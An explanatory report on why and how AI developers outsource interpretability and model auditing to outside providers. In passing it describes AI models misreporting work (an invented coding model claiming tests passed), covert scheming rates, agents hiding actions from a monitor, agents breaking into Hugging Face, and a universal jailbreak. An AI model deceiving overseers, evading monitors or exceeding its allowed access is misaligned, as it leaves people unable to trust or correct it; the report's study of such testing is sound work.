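# Outsourcing AI interpretability and model auditing to third-party providers

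## What is being outsourced, and to whom is the report addressed?

Third-party model auditing is the examination of an AI model, or of its developer's claims about it, by an organisation outside the company that built it. The developers, also called labs, are firms such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose models. The outside organisations, or providers, include nonprofit research groups, start-ups and consulting firms, and government institutes do much of the same testing. Some providers study what a model does when given a task, while others study the computation that produces the behaviour, a field called interpretability. Providers may deliver a piece of software, a private list of faults or a published verdict, and people loosely call all of these "audits".

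### What there is to examine

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well at predicting text and carrying out tasks. When a user types a question, the computer combines the text with the weights in a series of layers. Each layer produces intermediate values, called activations, which differ for every word of every conversation, while the weights stay fixed from one question to the next. Developers also save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Comparing checkpoints can show when an unwanted behavior began.

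Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving this text to several outside testers, because it can reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose when the answers alone would not.

In a behavioural evaluation, the evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and scores its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations measure what a system can do, for instance in hacking or biology, while others look for conduct that nobody asked for, such as lying. Interpretability studies the model's activations and weights directly.

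A small invented case shows the difference. A programmer asks a coding model to repair a program and run the tests. The model skips the tests and replies that all of them passed. The reply looks harmless, and an evaluator who scores replies will mark it correct unless she also checks the record of commands. An interpretability researcher can come at the same reply from another side. Beforehand she collects many statements by the model, some honest and some that contradict what the model had in front of it, and records the activations behind each one as a list of numbers $h$. She then fits a small classifier, a probe, which computes

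$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $w$ is a list of learned coefficients, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If $p$ comes out at 0.95 for "all tests passed", the probe has flagged a deception that the text did not give away. The flag is a reason to look and no more. The probe learned from the researcher's examples, and it may be picking up something that merely accompanied the falsehoods in them, such as guesswork or fiction.

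Real evaluations also struggle to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misconduct. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares the problem to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, so that he looks as lawful as an honest colleague and more successful. OpenAI worked with the provider Apollo Research to measure how often models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to the task. After training in which the models read and reasoned about rules against scheming, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models might have recognised the tests, and that the results depended on being able to read and trust the chain of thought. A lower rate alone cannot show whether a model has changed its behaviour or has only recognised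 the test. Activations offer a second line of evidence, which is a large part of the interest in outsourcing interpretability as well as testing.

### Tools, findings and assurance

A provider can supply a developer with tools. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, makes software for analysing the behaviour of AI agents (models that carry out tasks by acting on computers), and the company Goodfire has a platform for analysing model internals. If the developer's own staff run the software, read the output and decide what to do, the developer is still assessing itself.

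A provider can also examine the system itself and report its findings to the developer. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that the testers found two new vulnerabilities, at first thought them useless to an attacker, and then combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI needed these findings to repair the product, and nobody needed a verdict on the company.

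Findings can also concern the developer's methods. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them (trained them further) to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI asked outside assessors, including the evaluation nonprofit METR, to criticise the experiment's design and evidence rather than repeat it, which few outsiders could have afforded to do. OpenAI changed the procedure in response and, according to METR (2025), explained in its model card which recommendations it applied and why.

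An assurance report is written for someone other than the party responsible for what is being examined. Accountants have had to define assurance precisely, because people lend and invest money based on their reports. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), a national edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, defines an assurance engagement as one in which the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion that raises the confidence of "intended users other than the responsible party". Consulting falls outside this definition. The standard also gives the practitioner duties that a provider of tools or findings does not have. She must state whether her assurance is "reasonable" or "limited". Under reasonable assurance, she reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Under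 limited assurance, she does less work and reports whether anything came to her attention that suggests a material misstatement. If she cannot get the evidence for either, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, she must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

Much outside work on AI models falls somewhere between findings and assurance. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests, which may summarise what outsiders found. The reader then has the developer's account of a provider's work. This has some value, but the developer chose what to include, and the provider has not reported to the reader directly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards often leave out the methods and sometimes do not name the evaluators.

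### First, second and third parties

Standards bodies classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the maker assesses its own product. A second party has a user's interest in the product, according to *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary. Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) requires independence from both the supplier and users' interests. For example, a bank that tests a chatbot before buying it is a second party, and a laboratory with no stake on either side is a third party.

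Writers on AI disagree about who counts as a third-party auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts "ostensibly independent" auditors engaged specifically for the audit as third parties. Its example is a nonprofit that Facebook itself engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes all of a developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor and an unhired one a "third-party" auditor.

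A nonprofit that signs a confidentiality agreement with a developer, works on the developer's premises and accepts no fee is a second party under the contract test but a third party under the hiring test. Raji and colleagues conclude that the label matters less than the particular arrangements. In the AI industry, "third party" often means only "somebody other than the developer".

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification and evaluation, carried out with deep access to non-public information. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as "We tested the final version of the model." Evaluation measures the properties of a system or an organisation, such as how good a model is at writing malicious code. A high score on a test, even an outsider's, falls well short of an audit in this sense.

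### Why the addressee matters more than the technique

If the report is for the engineers who train the model, the probe that returned 0.95 is useful even if it is rough. They can tolerate many false alarms, since each takes up only an hour of somebody's time, and they can retrain the model if an alarm is real. A regulator can do almost nothing with the same number until she knows how often the probe is wrong, on which models and texts the provider checked it, what the provider asked to see and did not get, and whether the result breaches any standard. These questions arise because she cannot inspect the model herself, not because of the technique.

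ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, identifies three parties to an assurance engagement: the responsible party (here the developer), the practitioner (the provider) and the users of the report. It says that without a reasonably definable group of users, the practitioner may be unable to tell which criteria are suitable. A provider reporting to "everyone" therefore risks having no standard to apply. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) says that an outside audit must also reach an outcome, such as pass or fail, that its stakeholders can act on. A list of bugs, by contrast, needs no overall outcome and can leave out everything that worked.

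The addressee need not be the client. According to ICAEW, either the responsible party or the users may engage the practitioner. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes an example from British law on online platforms, the "skilled person's report". This report serves the communications regulator, Ofcom, which may either commission it directly or have the platform under scrutiny commission it, subject to Ofcom's approval.

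A report with a worthless method is worthless whoever it is addressed to, but the addressee determines how much the method has to prove. The same work can also give two readers very different information. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found, among other flaws, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the patches. The public therefore has partial assurance about the flaws and only OpenAI's word about the repairs.

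### Three kinds of customer

Developers mostly want to learn what is wrong while they can still change it, so the most valuable report for them is early, specific and frank, and may be one they would never publish. They also want something to show to others. These aims conflict, because a provider has to leave out details that an attacker could use when writing for publication, and has little reason to explain the limits of the work to outsiders when writing for engineers. In OpenAI's embedded assessments of November 2026, for example, the main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI's own researchers, while Apollo Research is to publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought that Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

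Other evaluators are customers too, though discussions of auditing seldom mention them. No single organisation is expert in biology, computer security, interpretability and corporate governance, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to subcontract or form consortia. An evaluator who buys a specialist's work or borrows a specialist's tools has to put her own name to the conclusion, so a headline finding is of little use to her. She wants the method in enough detail to rerun it, the raw transcripts, and an exact record of which checkpoint the specialist tested and which safeguards were switched off. METR long saw serving other evaluators as its main role. It said its priority was the science of evaluations, and that it hoped to build test protocols that governments, labs or other outsiders could run.

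Regulators want a result they can attach to a legal duty, from an author they can hold to account, with enough evidence to withstand a challenge from the company. They may also need confidential material that the public does not get. Brundage and colleagues propose full, unredacted reports for boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, with summaries or redacted versions for everyone else. A larger group of readers relies on the results without commissioning the work. It includes insurers pricing a model's risk, investors judging the company, and hospitals deciding whether to use the model in patient care. These readers can use assurance directly, but tools and private findings help them only indirectly, through the improvements the developer chooses to make.

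### From informal pilots to sudden demand

The idea predates the current models. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving outside auditors privileged and secure access to a developer's private information so they could check its claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. It conceded that nobody had yet established techniques for such audits.

In the first well-known attempts, in 2022 and 2023, ARC Evals tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals was a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later became METR. OpenAI did not let the team fine-tune GPT-4, and the team never had the version released to the public, although OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that a reliable judgment would require both. The work took place under confidentiality agreements, so the testers had no right or duty to report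 their results outside the labs, and nobody had formally agreed that those results would affect the release decision. When outsiders began to call METR an auditor, it objected that it had not had enough access for a proper evaluation. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations and asked people not to say that it had audited either model. In the terms above, the public had mistaken METR's findings for assurance.

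By 2024, critics complained that the labs hardly used outside evaluators. Many people in AI safety believed that METR routinely saw new models before release, but judging by public information, it seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. The critics at first found only one recent case of a lab sharing a model with an evaluator before release, a limited arrangement between Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute. They corrected the record when someone pointed out that Google had also let outside groups test a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, with the ability to turn its safety filters down or off. These groups could still reach the model only through its inputs and outputs.

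Outside testing then became a regular feature of major releases, at least at OpenAI. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the launch candidates, and that it reported their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". Its 2025 account of external testing lists independent evaluations, reviews of method, and sessions in which subject experts try a model on problems from their own work. The findings from all of these go to the developer first. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that most evaluators still had no more access than ordinary users and that assessments were one-off. They judged that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist, although they placed METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples at the lowest of their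 four levels of assurance. In that review, METR checked a developer's argument about risk rather than testing a model for it, which was a notable change from the pilots of 2022 and 2023.

On 29 May 2026 OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which gives advice on how to design valid tests. The subject drew attention beyond specialists in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually six, and that they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human researcher's. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) also disclosed incidents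 in outside testing, in which two external partners had found its models acting beyond the intended boundaries of the partners' cyber evaluations.

Developers now wanted outside evaluators and had views on what those evaluators should do. In mid-September Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators. On 22 September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one of these was time to fix problems before findings are published. A week later the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI cited the accord when it signed its agreements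 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November.

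## Why have the work done outside the developer?

OpenAI already employs people who test its models and people who study their internals, so signing its November agreements was a make-or-buy decision, a choice between doing the work in-house and hiring a supplier. OpenAI may also have considered combining the two by buying a supplier. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI looked into acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

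That purchase is a useful test of the arguments for outside work. If it had gone through, the same researchers could have run the same tools on the same models, and OpenAI would have gained their skills permanently, but the researchers would no longer have been outsiders. Some of the usual reasons for outsourcing would still apply after such a purchase, so they are really reasons to get more good people working on the problem. Others depend on the researchers being outsiders.

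### The market for lemons

Nobody outside a developer can directly see how safe its model is, and a developer with an unsafe model can claim it is safe as easily as one with a safe model. If both premises hold, a sensible listener learns almost nothing from the claim.

The economist George Akerlof worked out what happens in a used-car market when sellers know more about the cars than buyers do. In his example, which *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) retells, the dealer knows the engine is developing a problem and the buyer doesn't. Buyers who can't tell good cars from defective ones, or "lemons", will offer a price somewhere between what the two are worth. Owners of good cars would rather keep them than sell at that price. As the good cars leave the market, buyers lower their offers again, and eventually the dealers may be selling only lemons. Brundage and colleagues expect something similar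 in frontier AI, where careful developers spend more on safety than careless ones, who can make much the same claims.

When buyers can't tell good cars from lemons, the standard remedy is a signal that only sellers of good cars can show. Any seller can make a promise, but an independent mechanic's report works as a signal, provided the mechanic would have written something different about a lemon.

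A model's user may never find out that it is defective, whereas a car buyer usually discovers a lemon within months. *AI Certification* (2021) distinguishes "credence" attributes, which an individual would struggle to check but an organised third party could measure, from "Potemkin" attributes, which no outsider can identify without inside information. A chatbot's tendency to give worse medical advice to some patients is a credence attribute, since a hospital group could measure it over thousands of conversations. Whether the developer tested the version it released or an earlier one is a Potemkin attribute. An auditor without inside information knows no more about that than the customer does, so the lemons argument supports hiring third parties who have access to the company's information but gives little reason to hire those who don't.

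The other difference is that a bad car strands its buyer, while a model that helps a criminal write malware mostly harms people who never bought it. Customers may not pay extra to protect strangers. If they won't, even a perfectly credible audit would earn the developer little, and market demand alone would not give developers enough reason to buy audits. Law or public pressure would also be needed.

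Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, review the evidence and find that in practice sellers disclose selectively, delay bad news or bury it in complexity. An economist might still expect safe developers to prove their safety unprompted. The next-safest would then do the same to avoid looking like the worst, and so on until staying silent implied that a developer was unsafe. That reasoning holds when quality is verifiable and disclosure costs nothing.

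They also ran an experiment with a small market of AI systems. Participants worked on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each of ten rounds they could decide themselves or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Participants who were told nothing about the systems used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Others saw each system's accuracy score but not its data-quality score. This helped them avoid lemons, enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but it helped less when lemons dominated the market. A comparison group saw both scores and still delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

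A little reliable information can therefore help a lot, and more of it does not guarantee better decisions. But the experimenters supplied the scores themselves, so participants did not have to wonder whether a seller had made them up, which is the doubt an auditor is meant to remove.

The evidence for that comes from simpler products. According to the same review, restaurants improved their practices when hygiene grades became prominent, and buyers in experiments paid a sizeable premium for quality that a credible third party had vouched for. Published report cards on healthcare providers also changed behaviour, partly for the worse, because providers could improve their scores by being selective about patients. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers may be incompetent or captured by the industry, and gives TrustArc (formerly TRUSTe), which certified websites' privacy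 practices, as a notable case.

### What a clean report is worth

An invented example shows how much depends on the reporter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden defect, and that a sound model gets a clean report 95% of the time. The auditor catches a share $d$ of defects and reports a share $r$ of those she catches. A defective model then gets a clean report with probability $1-dr$, and by Bayes' rule the chance of a defect after a clean report is

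$$P(\text{defect}\mid\text{clean}) = \frac{0.10\,(1-dr)}{0.10\,(1-dr)+0.90\times 0.95}$$

| Who reports, and how | Chance that a defective model gets a clean report | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider catches 80% and reports everything | 20% | 2.3% |
| Outsider catches 80% and reports half of it | 60% | 6.6% |
| Developer's report is clean 95% of the time, defect or no defect | 95% | 10% |
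| In-house team catches 95%, as its own managers see it | 5% | 0.6% |
| Same team, when the company publishes half of what it catches | 52.5% | 5.8% |

In the third row, a clean report is equally likely whether the model is good or bad, so it doesn't change the reader's estimate of the chance of a defect.

Only the product of $d$ and $r$ counts, so candour can make up for a good deal of missing skill. An outsider who caught 47.5% of defects and reported them all would give the public the same assurance as an in-house team that catches 95% but whose employer publishes half. The last two rows show that, with these numbers, the company's managers learn more from their own staff (0.6% against 2.3% for the outsider), while the public learns more from the outsider (2.3% against 5.8% for the in-house team). This explains much of the disagreement about outsourcing, since both sides can be right about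 who does the more useful work.

The third row is an extreme case, since developers do publish unflattering results. OpenAI, for example, published the rates at which its models took covert actions. The 80% catch rate for auditors is also a guess, and the actual rate varies with the defect and the auditor's access.

### Who has a reason to look away?

People who work for a developer generally want the launch to go ahead. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that the company can meet its deadlines, and say a close-knit team can dismiss its own doubts even without such pressure. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites a catalogue of 43 "questionable research practices" that materially misrepresent what an AI system can do without amounting to explicit misconduct. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence complained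 at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker.

Using an outside evaluator reduces bias only if its incentives differ from the developer's, and often they differ only in part. When the developer decides whether to choose an evaluator again, the evaluator has some reason to be lenient, and experience in other industries suggests that auditors with such conflicts do worse work. Refusing a fee doesn't fully remove the conflict, because a nonprofit that wants access to the next model still needs the developer's goodwill.

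A developer could try to get the same benefit by promising in advance to publish every internal result, which would help if it kept the promise. But whether it has kept the promise is itself a Potemkin attribute, so someone from outside would have to go in and check. An acquisition would defeat this argument for outside work more completely than any other, because if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, Goodfire's researchers would have had the same stake in the launch as everyone else at OpenAI.

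### Fresh eyes

In the same example, a second auditor also catches 80% of defects and reports everything she finds. If her misses are independent of the first auditor's, two clean reports lower the chance of a defect to about 0.5%. If she runs the same tests and misses the same defects, the chance stays at 2.3%. By this argument, outsiders are most useful when they work differently from the people they are checking.

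The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, makes a similar distinction in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It uses "confirmation" for checking whether the developer's own tests were sound, for instance by rerunning them, and "robustness" for work in which outsiders choose their own methods. Rerunning a test can expose a bug in the original code, or a score that shifts when someone rewords the question slightly, but it won't find a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

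Outsiders have sometimes found what insiders had missed. The US government's attack on ChatGPT Agent is one example, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) credits the team's mix of expertise in cybersecurity and AI agents. Several of the November assessments are meant to find similar gaps. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from scores on its attempts), including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring).

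These finds are hard to weigh because outsiders' discoveries make news, while nobody publishes a count of the faults that internal teams found and fixed in the same months. Outside and inside evaluators may also think more alike than the argument assumes, since many of them read the same papers and use the same methods. An outside firm also isn't strictly necessary. The Frontier Model Forum counts internal assessors as a source of independent methods too, if they are sufficiently separate from the team whose work they examine. Goodfire could have offered a fresh perspective as a developer's subsidiary, at least for a while.

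### One provider, several developers

Suppose a tool for examining a model's internals takes 12 staff-months to build and 2 more to fit to each developer's systems. Four developers working separately would spend 4 × (12 + 2) = 56 staff-months, while one provider serving all four would spend 12 + 4 × 2 = 20. The saving shrinks as the developers' systems diverge, and disappears if the provider needs 11 staff-months to fit the tool to each one. Work on weights and activations is harder to reuse across models than a test that needs only questions and answers, because every developer has its own architecture and code.

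Access to scarce experts is as important a reason to outsource as access to tools. Few developers need a full-time virologist for every kind of virus, so OpenAI brought in subject experts for the biological testing of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The experts used a version of the model that answers any request and scored how much its guidance would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI also used a virology test from the provider SecureBio. The Frontier Model Forum calls this sort of work supplementation. It is close to ordinary hiring, since the developer gets expertise it lacks and the public benefits from the developer being better informed.

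An outside provider may also be able to compare developers, because rivals that won't open their training records to each other may each open them to the same outsider. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to use such access to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry. Within months, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a first attempt, a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on the risks from misaligned AI agents inside the companies. An in-house team could not have done this, however skilled, and a provider that belonged to one of the four would have struggled to get access to the other three.

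Brundage and colleagues hope that auditors who see several companies will spot patterns and spread good practice. This depends on wide participation, since a company that opts out saves the cost and exposes everybody to its weaknesses. But if a provider's method has a blind spot, all the developers it serves share that blind spot. A provider could also carry trade secrets from one lab to another, which AI companies fear, according to CNA.

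### The case for keeping the work inside

The people who built a system know where to look for problems. Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's internal team for attacking its own AI products, told the 2024 workshop that knowing a product well helps in understanding its potential harms. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, later wrote that the output of the AI agents they used was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". An employee with months of background might have known which files to open.

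Some work also needs infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major labs, which was OpenAI's reason for having outsiders review its gpt-oss experiments rather than run them. The labs are particularly strong in interpretability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have long had their own teams, which produce some of the field's leading research and can open any checkpoint without legal approval.

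Insiders can also work faster. An internal researcher can examine a checkpoint the day it appears and question the person who wrote the training code in person, while an outsider may be reviewing a version that no longer exists. For example, METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was expanding that system while they worked.

Outsourcing also adds security risks, because each additional organisation with access could leak a model or a secret. Outside tests can be hazardous in themselves. Some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and OpenAI blamed the two incidents at its testing partners on the combination of test configurations, controls and more capable models. Running the tests in-house doesn't remove that danger, as the July break-in by OpenAI's own agents showed.

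The most serious worry is that once a company has an outside report, its managers may treat safety as somebody else's job and cut back the internal work that would have caught more. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal safety processes and corporate governance but does not replace them, and hardly anyone disagrees. Brundage and colleagues write the same about auditing, and they don't think audits can replace regulation either.

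Brundage and colleagues disagree with the forum about who should decide when and how outside assessments happen. The forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", with developers engaging assessors at the times and depths they judge most likely to produce useful results. That makes sense for a company seeking help, but outsiders learn very little from an assessment when the developer chooses what the assessor can examine. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge. They complain that developers can now heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

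The other arguments for in-house work can be partly answered. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks, so secrecy is more a reason to set careful terms than to refuse outside access. Outsiders also know less partly because developers restrict what they can learn. In October METR said that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. Under the November terms, assessors from Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that employees are the people who "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied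 that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for embedded evaluations yet exist.

It makes sense for the people who know a system best to debug its training runs, but someone outside the developer needs to check claims meant for the public. Outside auditors will do this better if the developer's staff show them where to look.

### Government testers or private ones?

The outside provider can also be a government body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) or CAISI in the United States. Neither depends on a developer for its next contract. The usual argument for private providers is that governments can't hire enough specialists to do the work themselves.

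*Public vs Private Bodies*, a paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues presented at an AI ethics conference in 2024, examines nine existing oversight regimes for guidance. Most are American, and they include those covering civil aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, radio devices, medical software and audits of public companies' accounts. The paper scores each regime on features such as how uncertain the risks are, how much third parties could be harmed, how costly the checking is and how sensitive the information is. It then notes who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

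Government bodies did more of the work where the scores were high. In nuclear cybersecurity, they collect the evidence together with plant staff and judge it themselves. Private firms did most of the work where the risks are lower and there is a lot to audit, as with radio devices and company accounts. The paper attributes this pattern to a trade-off. Public bodies are more independent and can get security clearances and legal powers, but they are slow to change their budgets and staff. Auditors chosen by the company are flexible but may be lenient.

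From this reasoning, they recommended that public bodies take a direct part in AI tests that concern critical risks, need access to a model's internals or involve sensitive information. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits, and tests that need only questions and answers. Interpretability requires access to a model's internals, so their advice conflicts with OpenAI's choice in November of private providers for that work. They also thought a public body, though less efficient, might be able to do this much work because there are few frontier developers.

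The study is better evidence of how governments have divided the work than of how they should. It can't show that public auditors do a better job, because Stein and colleagues did not measure how well the nine regimes perform. They assumed that a regime works when its auditors suit its circumstances. Some of their measures are also crude. For example, they gauged public concern about a risk by counting news search results.

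It estimates that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of people for AI auditing, with up to a dozen on a single threat in the most demanding tests. Most public bodies would struggle to recruit that many, but private providers are short of the same people. Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI has six members. A government that hires evaluators away from METR doesn't increase the total number of evaluators, so the shortage favours private providers only if they can train and attract new specialists faster than a ministry can.

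Even a skilled, independent evaluator is limited if it has no authority over the developer, as AISI found with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that six hours of expert attack gave AISI a "universal jailbreak", a method for getting round the safeguards on the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the final version, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait until it could.

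Stein and colleagues also describe an arrangement between the two, in which a public body appoints private specialists. An auditor who wants another appointment then has to satisfy that body with her work. Goodfire or Apollo Research could examine the same models with the same tools, but OpenAI would no longer decide whether to hire them again.

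## Is there a market for interpretability and audit services?

A public body that wants to appoint private specialists needs specialists to choose from and money to pay them. Both are growing fast from a very small base. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since donors may spread a commitment over several years. METR still employs fewer than 50 people full-time. Vals AI, a start-up that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and also announced a $40 million funding round in August.

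That money comes from donors and investors. Customers do pay for interpretability tools and research, and some of the prices are public, but there is barely a market yet for assurance that outsiders can rely on. METR, the best-known evaluator, takes no payment for assessing risks. The clearest case of a paid assessor is Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic pays directly for Faculty's staff to work inside the company, where they will test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values.

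In the table, a dash stands for an unconfirmed entry.

| Provider | Legal form | What it offers | Who uses it | Latest funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | Risk assessments, tests of autonomous abilities, reviews of developers' own risk reports | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | About $71 million in commitments (August 2026) |
| Apollo Research | – | Tests for deception, scheming and sabotage | OpenAI | – |
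| Transluce | Nonprofit | Software for analysing AI agents, assessments of developers' evaluations | OpenAI | – |
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation | Interpretability platform, staffed research projects | OpenAI, Microsoft, Mayo Clinic, Arc Institute | $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation (February 2026) |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Stress tests of systems that monitor AI agents | OpenAI | – |
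| Irregular | Company | Security and hacking evaluations | OpenAI | – |
| Vals AI | For-profit start-up | Benchmarks for industry-specific tasks | – | $40 million round (August 2026) |
| Faculty | Part of Accenture | Embedded staff who test safeguards and model behaviour | Anthropic | Anthropic pays for the embedded work |

OpenAI uses six of the eight. It referred to Irregular by its former name, Pattern Labs, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with earlier models and with its pre-release checkpoints. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders.

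### Goodfire's products and prices

Goodfire is the best test of whether anyone will pay for interpretability as a service. Its first hosted product, Ember, let programmers work with the internals of open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire said its early users included the Japanese company Rakuten and Apollo Research, which is itself a third-party provider.

Goodfire's current product, Silico, began as software for its own researchers. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans experiments, runs them and returns the results. Silico costs enterprises $1,000 a month per seat, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam. Projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost $1 million or more.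 A $1 million project brings in about the same revenue as 83 seats do in a year.

Investors put $50 million into the interpretability start-up Goodfire in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, according to the company's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Anthropic took part, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'* cites a report that this was its first investment in another start-up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computations, one of the best bets for making AI models understandable and steerable. Anthropic contributed only $1 million to the round, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome.

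In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, bringing its total funding to $209 million (Torrence, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, Bloomberg). Goodfire's announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, lists two main uses for its platform, which are building and monitoring models and extracting scientific knowledge from them. For example, Goodfire examined a biological model made by Prima Mente and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Customers like these want a better model or a discovery, and nobody else has to rely on Goodfire's assessment of the model.

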